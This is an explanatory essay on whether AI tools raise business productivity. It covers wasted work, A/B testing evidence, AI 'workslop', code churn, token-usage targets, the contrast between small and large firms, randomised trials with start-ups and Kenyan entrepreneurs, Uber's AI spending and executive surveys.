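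## Wasted work inside firms

If a receptionist builds a booking tool and the clinic soon abandons it, her hours were wasted work: the clinic paid for them, but its customers got nothing. Companies wasted effort long before AI, and a coding agent speeds up useless work as readily as useful work. Four kinds of waste could each occur at the veterinary software firm:

- Features that nobody wants. The firm adds birthday cards for pets, and no clinic turns them on.
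- Work that others must redo. A salesperson sends the programmers a long AI-written summary of what clinics want, and half of it is wrong, so they ring the clinics themselves.
- Effort aimed at a metric. The firm counts pull requests, so a programmer submits one change as five.
- Saved time that goes nowhere. An agent saves the tester an hour, which he spends on a report that nobody reads.

Trying ideas that fail is sometimes necessary. If a firm can find one good feature only by trying five, trying the other four is part of finding it. The avoidable waste comes from finishing those four, shipping them and maintaining them for years.

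### Inefficiency before AI

In 1966 the economist Harvey Leibenstein used the term "X-inefficiency" for the gap between what a firm produces and what it could produce with the same people and equipment. Most economists then studied a different loss, which arises when monopolies or tariffs lead a country to make too much of one thing and too little of another. They often put it at well under 1% of national income. Leibenstein thought firms lost far more by being badly run. One of his examples was two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For years, workers at one produced nearly twice as much as workers at the other. The less productive refinery began to catch up only when new managers took over, with the same workforce.

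George Stigler objected in 1976 that people who could work harder but don't are getting something else they want, such as an easier day, so economists shouldn't count the difference as a loss. That is a fair point about workers who take it easy, but it's less convincing when someone makes a slide deck that neither they nor their audience wanted.

Richard Cyert and James March wrote in 1963 about "organisational slack", the money and time a firm has beyond what it needs to keep going. They saw some good in it, because slack helps a firm survive a bad year and lets staff try ideas they couldn't justify in advance. But slack also means that a productivity gain may never reach customers or owners. If AI saves the veterinary software firm 1,000 hours and no rival threatens it, longer meetings could use up all of those hours without the firm losing any of the clinics it serves.

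### How often new features help

Large websites have the best evidence on unwanted features, because they try out changes in A/B tests, which are randomised trials like the shopping platform's. Microsoft tested ideas that its staff had thought worth building, and only about a third improved the measure they targeted, such as clicks or sales, according to Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009) in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*. Another third made no clear difference, and the rest did harm.

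Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected success rates from several other companies, and most were lower.

| Company or product | Ideas that improved the target measure | Apparent successes that are really luck |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb's search | 8% | 26% |

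The last column follows from the middle one. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 help. A test of the usual size detects 80 of those. About 2.5% of the other 900, or 22.5, look like improvements by chance. So 22% of the 102.5 apparent successes don't help, but the company will probably keep and maintain them anyway.

These rates are rough because companies define success differently. They may also exaggerate the waste, since teams are more likely to test ideas they doubt. However, Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still had a success rate below 50%. Bing's engineers point out that success is rarer in products that teams have already improved many times, so a young product may have more obvious improvements left to make. A security fix can also be valuable without changing how often users click.

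The gains are also very unequal. *The inequality of A/B testing* cites a study of Bing by Eduardo Azevedo and colleagues, in which the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. One change to how Bing displayed advertisements raised its revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. The company had underrated the change before testing it.

Staff are poor at spotting such ideas in advance. The Microsoft team once offered a polo shirt to anyone who could guess the results of at least six of eight past tests. Each test had three possible answers, so random guessing would get 2.7 right on average. More than 200 people entered. They averaged 2.3 correct guesses, and nobody got six.

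### Shipping three times as many changes

Suppose a firm ships 100 changes a year. Twenty of them help, and each of those adds 0.1% to revenue, for a total of 2%. With coding agents, the firm ships 300. It had already chosen its best ideas, so the extra 200 changes help half as often (10% of the time) and half as much (0.05% each). The 20 that help add another 1%, so tripling output raises the total gain by half, from 2% to 3%.

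Whether the extra changes are worth making depends on the firm's size. They bring in $6,000 a year, or $30 each, at the veterinary software firm, which has revenue of $600,000. By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied was spending about $19 on Claude Code per pull request. At that price, the veterinary software firm would have $11 left per change, enough to pay for about 15 minutes of someone's time. At a company with revenue of $600 million, the same changes would bring in $30,000 each.

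The example also assumes that failed changes do no harm. Suppose instead that 30 of the extra 200 each cut revenue by 0.05%. Together they cut it by 1.5%, more than the successful changes among the 200 add. The firm's total gain falls to 1.5%, less than when it shipped only 100 changes. If it tested every change and dropped the harmful ones, it would keep the full 3%.

Firms that don't test changes can take a long time to notice harm. Microsoft's Office Online site once replaced a yes-or-no rating with five stars and lost more than 80% of its responses. The team needed eight months to detect the problem, analyse it and replace the new version. Small firms mostly have too few visitors to run such tests. If 3.7% of visitors buy something, a site needs about 42,000 visitors in each test group to reliably detect a 10% rise in that rate.

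The assumption that the extra changes are worse than the first 100 matters most, because it holds only if the firm knows which of its ideas are best. The polo-shirt quiz suggests that people often don't. If a firm picks ideas no better than chance, the extra 200 will be about as good as the first 100, and revenue will rise by 6%. Trying more ideas also helps when gains are unequal, since 300 ideas as varied as Bing's would include about six from the top 2%, while 100 would include about two.

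But the quiz may have used tests with surprising results, and choosing between two versions of a page is harder than spotting a feature that no clinic has asked for. Each new feature also competes with the others for the same customers' attention. A large firm could find out how fast its ideas get worse by building and testing a random sample from the bottom of its list.

### AI-made work that colleagues have to fix

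"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports a survey of 1,150 full-time US workers. Of these, 41% recalled a specific case of receiving workslop, and 53% admitted that at least some of the AI-made work they sent colleagues was unhelpful or poor. Niederhoffer and Robichaux work for BetterUp, which sells coaching to companies, and the paper's recommended remedies include training and more trust within teams.

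BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* puts the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, and at $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% or so of employees who received workslop. Spread over all employees, the cost is about $75 a month each, just over 1% of the pay of someone who earns $6,000 a month. This estimate also depends on how accurately people remember the time each incident took to sort out.

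JetBrains, which makes software for programmers and sells AI coding tools, has reported a larger loss of time among its own staff. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question had dealt with colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-made, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads encountered such material more often than other staff. BetterUp found a similar pattern, with 54% of managers receiving workslop in a month, compared with 38.5% of other workers.

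Not all of those 1.6 hours were lost because of AI, since people would also have spent time reading a document that a colleague wrote without it. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that employees produced bad memos and slides well before AI. It's hard to tell how much of the problem is new without an older survey with the same questions about them.

However, AI changes who does the work. Even a bad memo used to take its author some effort to write. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 18.9% of respondents described AI as moving work to the reader instead of removing it. One complained about colleagues who send AI text and ask others to verify it: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

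A few bad pieces of work can also delay everything behind them. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this with queueing theory and warns that an average time saving can overstate a firm's gain when AI's errors create work for someone else. For tasks that arrive at random, a standard formula gives the average wait before work on a task begins:

W = r × M / (2 × (1 − b))

Here r is the number of tasks that arrive per minute, M is the average of the squared task times, and b is the share of time the worker is busy. Suppose an editor receives a document every 75 minutes on average, and each takes exactly 60 minutes. She is busy 80% of the time, M is 3,600, and a document waits two hours on average. With AI, nine documents in ten take her 30 minutes each, but the tenth contains a hidden error and takes four and a half hours. Her average time per document falls from 60 minutes to 54. But M rises to 8,100,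 because squaring gives long tasks more weight, and the average wait rises to three hours and 13 minutes.

### Code that developers soon rewrite

Code churn is code that developers add and then delete or rewrite soon after. Nearly all the published figures come from companies that sell tools for tracking software teams. AI Directory lists several in its summary of a TechCrunch report. Waydev's chief executive said managers see developers accept 80–90% of AI-written code at first, but that later revisions can leave only 10–30% of it in use. GitClear found 9.4 times as much churn among regular AI users as among non-users. Faros AI reported that churn rose by 861% where teams used AI heavily.

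Churn can rise sharply mainly because programmers are writing more code. Suppose a programmer used to write 1,000 lines a month and rewrite 50 of them. If AI lets her write 8,000 and she rewrites 470, her churn is 9.4 times as high, but the share she rewrites has only gone from 5% to 5.9%. Waydev's figure is more worrying because it is a share. Even so, a team that writes eight times as much code and keeps 20% of it, compared with 80% before, ends up with twice as much lasting code, though its reviewers have had to deal with eight times as much.

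Rewriting also matters less when code takes little effort to produce. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and similar tools. Some were moving towards what the researchers call "regenerative software", where the team keeps the specifications and tests and lets an agent rebuild the program when needed. Churn would then be very high and mostly harmless, and the hours people spend on code before discarding it would measure waste better than the number of lines discarded. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers undid fell slightly as output doubled, so heavy AI use doesn't always increase the share of work that is discarded.

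### Rewards for using more AI

Some employers now judge staff partly by how many tokens they use. This has led to "tokenmaxxing", or using AI to raise the count. Munis (2026) reports that an employee at Meta built a leaderboard of the company's top 250 users, with titles such as "Token Legend". According to Fortune (2026), total usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million for each of Meta's 85,000 workers. The leaderboard disappeared after the press reported on it.

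Meta's leaderboard was one employee's own project, but Agarwal and colleagues report that Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, writes that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately waste tokens to reach such targets. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon staff gave AI irrelevant tasks to raise their usage numbers. Amazon had told them that these numbers wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several suspected they would. These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured what share of tokens is wasted this way.

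Token counts are a poor guide to output even when nobody is trying to raise them. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers for five weeks at JetBrains, which had no target for token use. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, a week at the 90th percentile of token use took between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. The engineers chose how much to use AI, so these figures don't show what would happen if a manager forced them to use more.

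Much of the use that led to no commit may have been worthwhile. Weeks without any commits accounted for only 4% of tokens. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at most about two fifths of all tokens had no connection to the week's commits, a figure that includes tokens used for research, planning and data analysis. When they asked technical staff what value the agents had brought, 59% named "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Some of this experimentation and learning will turn out to be waste and some a good investment, but we can't tell which from token counts.

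When staff use AI pointlessly to meet a target, their employer still pays the company that sells it, so AI sales overstate the technology's value to buyers. IBM notes that Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget by the end of April, though that could also mean that Uber's engineers found AI unusually helpful.

### Where saved hours go

The best data on saved time come from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Among those who used chatbots, 85% said they moved the time they saved to other tasks, and about 30% spent more time on the same tasks. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. (People could give more than one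 answer.)

So most of the saved time went into more work, but it's unclear whether that work was worth anything. Neither pay nor recorded hours changed noticeably, and the results rule out average effects above 2%. The study's data on firms' finances stopped in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so it can't show whether employers earned more.

Flat pay doesn't show that the saved time was wasted. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average saving of 3% of working time, or just over an hour of Denmark's 37-hour working week. If all of it had gone into useful work and employees had received half the gain, their pay would have risen by 1.5%, which is too little for the newer version to rule out.

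Some of the time went into work that AI had created. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users had new workloads because of them. Checking AI's output and making sure it followed the rules accounted for 35% of the new AI-related tasks. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot still had extra work, largely because their students used them. The time a teacher spends detecting AI-written homework only makes up for a problem that chatbots created. Another 26% of the new tasks involved fitting AI into the workplace, which takes time now but may bring benefits later.

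The Danish data are from 2024, before coding agents became common. More recent surveys of software workers report larger savings, but also new demands on their time. In *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), 54.5% of respondents said AI saved them at least four hours a week, and 36.4% said that revising too many times with it meant more work needed review. A worker quoted in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) said that bosses who expect faster work are "giving me more work to do in less time". Harris (2026), in *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*, reports similarly mixed results from a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for organising such work. Workers estimated all these savings themselves, and METR's first trial showed that people can feel faster while working more slowly.

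### Whether AI multiplies waste or removes it

A high level of waste doesn't by itself reduce the gain from AI. If 30% of a firm's work is useless both before and after it adopts AI, 20% more output still means 20% more value. Value grows by a smaller percentage than output only if the extra work is worse than the old work or gets in other people's way.

On a pessimistic reading, firms use AI to build ideas they had rightly rejected, write reports they had never had time for, and send more of both to the same busy colleagues. Chen and Stratton's data fit this view fairly well, since code and pull requests rose after firms adopted agents while finished projects did not rise measurably. Incentives add to the problem. In 2009, Kohavi and colleagues observed that most goals for software teams at Microsoft were about shipping products and did not mention the effect on customers. A team with such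 goals can use a coding agent to ship more and appear more successful without helping customers.

A more hopeful view is that AI lets firms cut wasted work. A team can build a rough version of a feature in an afternoon, show it to a few clinics and drop it if they aren't interested, instead of first spending three months building it. An agent can also write the weekly report that nobody reads, which is still useless but now costs a few cents instead of taking up an hour of someone's time. A firm could then produce the same value with fewer people, or move some of its staff to more useful work.

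Arcolano's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* offers some support for the hopeful reading. Arcolano is head of research at Jellyfish, the vendor whose records Chen and Stratton used. Companies where at least 75% of engineers regularly used AI finished up to 56% more projects per 100 engineers than those where fewer than 25% did, and the projects were no smaller. But he compared different companies over the same three months, and well-run companies may have adopted AI sooner. Chen and Stratton largely avoided this problem by following the same firms over time, so their result deserves more weight.

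Large staff cuts could help decide between the two readings by showing how much of its work a firm needed. Elon Musk said Twitter had just under 8,000 employees when he bought it in October 2022 and about 1,500 by April 2023. The service stayed online, with some outages, although coding agents weren't yet available to replace the missing engineers. This suggests that much of the earlier work wasn't necessary to keep the site running from month to month. That work may still have had value, since advertising revenue fell by about half, though advertisers had several other reasons to leave.

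In 2022, 61 British companies tried a four-day week at full pay, and their average revenue barely changed over six months. The companies had volunteered, and there was no comparison group, but the result also suggests that some firms can cut a few hours of work per person without losing sales, even without AI.

A better study would compare staff cuts of equal size at firms that use AI heavily and firms that hardly use it. If sales and customer renewals held up at both, the work had been waste, and the firms could have dropped it without AI. If they held up only at the heavy users, AI had taken over work that customers needed. If they fell at both, the work had been valuable and AI could not yet do it. Firms usually cut staff when they expect poor sales, so researchers would need cuts made for another reason, such as a parent company ordering every subsidiary to shrink by 15%. They would also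 need to wait at least two years, since neglected maintenance can take that long to drive customers away.

Firms that keep all their staff can check their own records for signs that AI has multiplied wasted work. If the number of features doubles but the number used by at least one in ten customers stays the same, most of the added features are waste. To test internal work, a manager could stop a random half of the regular reports for two months and count how many people ask for them.

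## Small companies and large companies compared

Small companies may turn more of AI's output into revenue than large ones do, partly because they produce fewer unread reports. The veterinary software firm, for example, has only five people. Small firms also need fewer approvals, and they often have newer software and more room to grow. But large firms have other advantages, and almost no study has compared the two directly.

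### The case for small firms

Coordination takes time because people have to keep one another informed and reach agreement. Five people form ten pairs who may need to talk to each other (5 × 4 ÷ 2), while 50 people form 1,225. Large firms avoid most of these conversations by dividing people into teams with managers, but a change that affects several teams then needs approval from several managers.

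Suppose a feature takes three days to code at both a small firm and a large one. The small firm's founder then needs two days to check and release it. At the large firm, the lawyers, the security staff and two other teams need 27 days to do the same. If a coding agent cuts the coding to 0.3 days, the small firm delivers the feature in 2.3 days instead of five, or 2.2 times as fast. The large firm takes 27.3 days instead of 30, or 1.1 times as fast.

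These figures describe how long a customer waits for one feature. A large firm can have hundreds of features awaiting approval at once, so slow approvals reduce the number it releases in a year only if the approvers don't have enough time to review them all. This seems to have happened with code reviewers at the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied.

In a very small firm, the person who writes the software may also sell it. If a clinic won't subscribe because the program can't print vaccination certificates, she can have an AI agent build the feature and call the clinic back the next day. In a large firm, the same request goes from a salesperson to a product manager to a programmer, and any of them can misunderstand or delay it.

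Small firms often have less old code too. At the company that set out to double its output, AI raised output much more in new projects than in old ones. But this advantage depends on a firm's age, and some small firms are old. McElheran (2026) used US Census data from 2017 and 2021, before generative AI, to study firms that adopted AI in production. Productivity fell at first and rose later, and young firms fared better than older ones, especially start-ups that were trying to grow.

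Finally, a small firm is more likely to be held back by a shortage of labour than by a shortage of customers. If a country has 30,000 veterinary clinics, a software firm that serves 500 of them can double its sales by winning another 500, which is less than 2% of the market. A firm that already serves 20,000 can't double its sales without finding something else to sell. However, clinics that switch to the small firm usually leave a rival. The economy gains only if those clinics get better or cheaper software, so revenue growth at small firms can exaggerate what AI adds to national income.

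### The case for large firms

A large firm can offer each improvement to far more people. Uber had 215 million monthly customers in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). A change that earned it one more cent a month from each customer would be worth about $26 million a year, while the same gain from each of 500 clinics would be worth $60 a year.

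Cheap coding may even strengthen this advantage. Malo and colleagues point out that a software seller can spread development costs over many customers, and that distribution and service can protect a firm even when its product becomes easy to copy. If the five-person firm invents a clever reminder system, a large competitor can now copy it in a week and switch it on for 20,000 clinics. The competitor also has records of millions of appointments, which it can use to learn which reminders work best.

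McElheran et al. (2025) describe the same conflict in research on earlier technologies. Large firms benefit from scale and from better-developed ways of working, but pay more to change them. In early data on AI, large firms led adoption, but fast-growing start-ups were also unusually likely to use it in production.

Both cases can be right, because one is mostly about percentage gains and the other about dollar gains. If AI raises revenue by 20% at a firm with sales of $600,000, the gain is $120,000. If it raises revenue by 1% at a firm with sales of $600 million, the gain is $6 million, or 50 times as much.

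### A trial with 515 start-ups

The best causal evidence on small firms comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a randomised trial with 515 start-ups from around the world. The start-ups were in an online training programme run by the business school INSEAD, and the median team had four people. About half had launched a product and about a third had revenue when they joined, according to Buteau's summary of the paper.

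Every start-up received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and other tools, and three hours of technical training a week. The groups differed only in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. One group of 260 start-ups studied standard advice on subjects such as finding the right customers, while the other 255 studied how particular companies had reorganised their work around AI. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes several of these cases. FazeShift, for example, looked at how a clerk collects unpaid invoices by copying figures between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website. It then used AI for the whole sequence and left people to deal with the exceptions, instead of just helping the clerk write emails faster.

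The table shows how the start-ups that studied these cases compared with the others.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 instead of 6.1 (+44%) |
| Tasks completed | +12% |
| Chance of launching a product | +4.7 percentage points |
| Chance of winning paying customers | +11 percentage points (+18%) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | −39.5%, or about $220,000 less |
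| Demand for labour | no change |

Because both groups had the same tools, the trial measures what founders gain from learning where to use AI they already have, not what AI is worth to a start-up. Kim and colleagues call the difficulty of finding those uses the "mapping problem", and their results suggest it is a serious bottleneck. Founders without the case studies mostly used AI for obvious jobs such as drafting text.

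The extra tasks were nearly all internal, such as building products and making financial models. The start-ups did not hold more meetings with investors or do more selling. So the trial does not directly support the idea that small firms benefit because the same person builds and sells, though a better product may have made each sales conversation more successful.

Revenue rose far more than the number of tasks, the opposite of the pattern in software records, where gains shrink on the way from code to releases. Part of the reason is that most of these start-ups were earning little or nothing. A firm with one customer doubles its revenue by finding a second. One participant went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue, from four customers, during the ten-week programme, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

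The gains were also largest among the top tenth of firms. Suppose there are two groups of 250 start-ups. In both groups, the bottom 225 firms bring in $1,000 each. The top 25 bring in $10,000 each in the first group and $27,000 each in the second. The second group's total revenue is $900,000, about 1.9 times the first group's $475,000, even though 90% of its firms brought in nothing extra. The real gains were probably spread more widely than this, but a founder shouldn't expect a few workshops to double her revenue.

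Researchers often register a trial's main outcomes in advance so that they can't pick the most flattering results later. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, named three: the number of AI uses, a combined index of progress, and whether the firm was still operating six months after the programme. They also planned to measure revenue and the capital sought, but as secondary outcomes. The 1.9 figure is one of many secondary results, and some of those will look impressive by luck. The paper came out in March 2026, less than six months after the workshops ended in October, so it was too early to tell whether more of the firms would survive.

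The fall in capital sought needs particular caution because it measures only how much founders hoped to raise. One case study featured Ranger, a company that put off raising money by selling a service from its first day. Founders who heard this story may have asked for less because the workshop recommended it, or they may really have needed less. Only their later spending and fundraising could show whether they needed less.

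The start-ups also reported their own progress every week. Founders who had just spent an hour hearing about uses of AI may have remembered more of their own uses, although that is less likely to explain a difference in revenue. *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary by thinkingaides written with the help of AI, adds that the trial did not measure the quality of the extra work. Its example is a start-up that used an AI agent to plan clinical trials. If nobody with medical training checked the plans, a mistake could cost much more than the agent saved.

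### An AI adviser in Kenya

Most small businesses are not start-ups in a selective international programme. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to a business adviser built on GPT-4 and measured the firms' revenues and profits.

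The adviser had no detectable effect on average. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that firms already doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while firms already doing well may have done over 15% better. The evidence for a gap between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for a gain among the stronger firms.

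If the two groups were equally large, the average change would be a rise of about 2.5%, which is easy to miss in data as noisy as small firms' sales. But if each strong firm sold three times as much as each weak one, total sales would rise by nearly 9%, even though half of the owners were worse off.

The weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice to the stronger ones, but chose different parts of it to follow. The trial points to the kind of judgement that a hypothetical café owner would need if she were told she could cut her prices, advertise more or add a new dish. She would have to know which of these suits her customers, and an adviser that has never seen the café can't be sure. In a firm with one owner, a bad decision can go ahead because nobody else has to approve it.

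The start-up trial did not find the same divide. According to Nielsen, firms that were already ahead at the start did not gain much more from the case studies than the others. Koning worked on both trials, but the start-ups saw detailed examples of what had worked elsewhere and had experienced mentors, while the Kenyan owners had to judge general advice by themselves. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model might give weaker firms fewer bad ideas to choose from.

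### AI use by firm size

Large firms are more likely to say they use AI. The US Census Bureau sends its business survey to about 200,000 firms every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the results up to the release of 22 October, averaged over six surveys. AI use was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% among those with 100 to 249, 27.9% among those with 50 to 99 and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49. Among the smallest firms, AI use was about a fifth in August (Poleg, *AI adoption by firm size*).

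These figures are much higher than those from before November 2025, mainly because the Bureau changed its question. It used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks whether it uses AI in any business function. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) shows that the new wording also strengthened the link between firm size and AI use. Another survey it examines finds less difference among the smaller size classes.

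Asking whether a firm uses AI at all favours large firms, because a single employee's use is enough for a yes. If every employee had the same 1% chance of using AI at work, about 5% of firms with five employees would report using it, compared with 92% of firms with 250. The real gap is far smaller, so an employee of a small firm may well be more likely to use AI than an employee of a large one.

The survey also provides little information about how much firms use AI. An insurer with 5,000 staff and a chatbot for its marketing department would give the same answer as a two-person company that uses AI agents for all its work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses a more detailed set of Census questions from the winter of 2025–26 and finds that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

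Large and small firms also reported similar effects of AI on jobs. In the same winter, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment over the past six months, with little variation by firm size (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

### Tiny companies with high revenue

Stories about small firms and AI often feature a company with few employees and large sales. In July 2025 the Swedish start-up Lovable, which had 45 employees, announced that its sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year, eight months after it launched its product. That is about $2.2 million per employee, compared with $120,000 at the veterinary software firm.

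Lovable sells an AI tool that builds websites and apps from a written description. Its sales are evidence that people will pay for AI, but not that AI makes small firms in other industries more productive. Much of Lovable's revenue goes to the companies whose AI models it uses. If it paid them 60% of its revenue, it would have about $900,000 per employee left before other costs.

The start-ups in the trial may have benefited from the same demand. The workshops encouraged founders to build AI into their products as well as use it in their work. If customers in 2025 were especially keen to buy products with AI in them, some of the extra revenue came from selling AI rather than from working more efficiently.

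Famous successes are also a biased sample, a problem known as survivorship bias. Suppose 10,000 people each start a one-person company with the help of AI. Twenty earn $1 million a year, and the other 9,980 earn an average of $2,000. The average income across all 10,000 is about $4,000, but journalists write about the twenty, and most of the others have closed by the time anyone compiles a list of one-person companies. The trial avoided this bias by choosing the two groups before anyone knew which firms would succeed and tracking nearly all of them.

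More people are starting companies alone. Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, reported that the proportion of new American start-ups with a single founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to about 36% in the first half of 2025. But much of this rise came before coding agents existed. Applications to start a business in the United States also rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. AI may have kept the numbers high since then, but a count of new companies can't show how many would exist without it, or how many will ever have a customer.

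Start-ups built around AI seem to need fewer people. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that they are 25% smaller than other start-ups and have lower shares of managers and entry-level staff. The lower share of managers fits the argument about coordination costs. However, smaller firms are not necessarily more productive, and these firms also hire more senior people from elite universities, who would probably do well with or without AI.

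Among larger companies, Rice (2026) used managers' calls with investors to identify which of 13,331 firms had adopted AI. Adopters were already larger and faster-growing, so simply comparing the two groups would have meant attributing earlier success to AI. Since late 2022, adopters' employment growth has slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year, while the estimated gain in their revenue per employee is of borderline statistical significance. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* describes a similar problem in another study, where several measures of AI adoption predicted revenue growth less well after researchers accounted for company size, industry and earlier growth.

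### Uber's spending on coding agents

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months because it had encouraged its roughly 5,000 engineers to use coding agents and ranked teams by how much they used them. In May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect this use to better features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). More software might be shipping, but he could not say that Uber was producing, for example, 25% more useful features.

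Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool (Willison, 2026, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*). It also moved simple jobs to cheaper models and showed engineers what each session cost. These measures seem to have worked. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that weekly requests to agents rose 9.4-fold between February and August, while total spending on AI stayed roughly level from April. By August, agents accounted for more than 70% of Uber's pull requests.

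None of this answers Macdonald's question. Medisetty, an engineer at Uber, writes that the company tracks whether each of its automated agents is becoming cheaper "per unit of value delivered". But the units are merged pull requests, completed reviews and resolved alerts, which measure output.

Uber's accounts can't show whether AI coding tools pay off either. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.8 billion, 10% more than a year earlier, and its operating income rose by 30% to $1.4 billion, secwatch.observer reports. If 5,000 engineers each spent $1,500 a month on one tool, the cost would be $90 million a year, or about 1.6% of operating income at that quarter's rate. Even if the tool had earned back twice its cost, the gain would be almost impossible to see among changes in insurance costs, fares and the number of trips.

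In September Uber announced that it was cutting 3,300 jobs, about a tenth of its workforce. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said AI was partly responsible for "real tailwinds" in productivity, and that Uber would use the savings for lower prices and other improvements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Uber’s CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price*). If Uber does lower its prices, passengers will receive some of the benefit, and Uber's revenue will understate the total. But the cuts are weak evidence that AI had taken over the work of 3,300 people, because Khosrowshahi originally explained them as a way to simplify management, and self-driving taxis were threatening Uber's business at the time.

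Uber also illustrates why large firms can spend on AI with less certainty of a return than small ones can. Its revenue is roughly $1.8 million a year per employee, so $18,000 a year for an AI tool is about 1% of that. At the veterinary software firm, spending the same amount on each of its five people would take 15% of revenue. A small firm that spent that much with no clear return would probably notice within a few months and stop.

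### The missing comparison

Researchers have compared small firms with similar small firms, in trials with start-ups and Kenyan businesses, and have followed large companies over time. They have not randomly assigned the same AI tools and training to both small and large firms and then compared revenue. The case for small firms therefore combines a good trial of four-person teams with disappointing results from much larger companies, which had different tools, products and customers. The measures also differ. Kim and colleagues measured revenue in a ten-week trial, while most researchers studying large companies have counted code or finished projects. The contrast might have looked quite different if researchers had measured only revenue from new products at large companies, or only closed tasks at small firms.

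Veterinary clinics would allow a fairer test. Some are independent, and others belong to chains whose head offices must approve new software and changes to the way staff work. Clinics of both kinds are often about the same size and do the same work. Researchers could offer an AI booking assistant, with the same training, to a random half of the independent clinics and a random half of the chains, then compare the change in each clinic's income over two years. The chains might gain less because of the approvals, or more because one clinic's discovery can spread to all the others. To separate these effects, the researchers could let some of the chain clinics use the assistant however they liked, without asking head office.

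## Company accounts, executive surveys and national productivity figures

Until someone runs a trial like that, the broadest evidence on whether AI makes businesses richer comes from executives' estimates, company accounts and national statistics. These sources cover far more firms than any trial, but they mix AI's effect with everything else that happened to those firms in the same years.

### What executives report

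*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, most of them chief executives or finance chiefs, between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the American, British and German surveys, and a university ran the Australian one. The American and British surveys recruit executives by telephone to confirm their identities and do not pay them, because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

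| | Firms using AI | Executives who saw no effect on productivity in the past three years | Average gain expected in the next three |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

More than 90% of the executives also said AI had not changed the number of people they employed. They expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees, when asked the same question, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

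Executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall in productivity of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. For the averages, Yotzov and colleagues counted each small effect as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by 0.29% in three years, or about 0.1% a year. The forecast of 1.4% depends heavily on the 12% of executives who expected a large gain. If their firms gain 15% each instead, the average will be about 2.3%.

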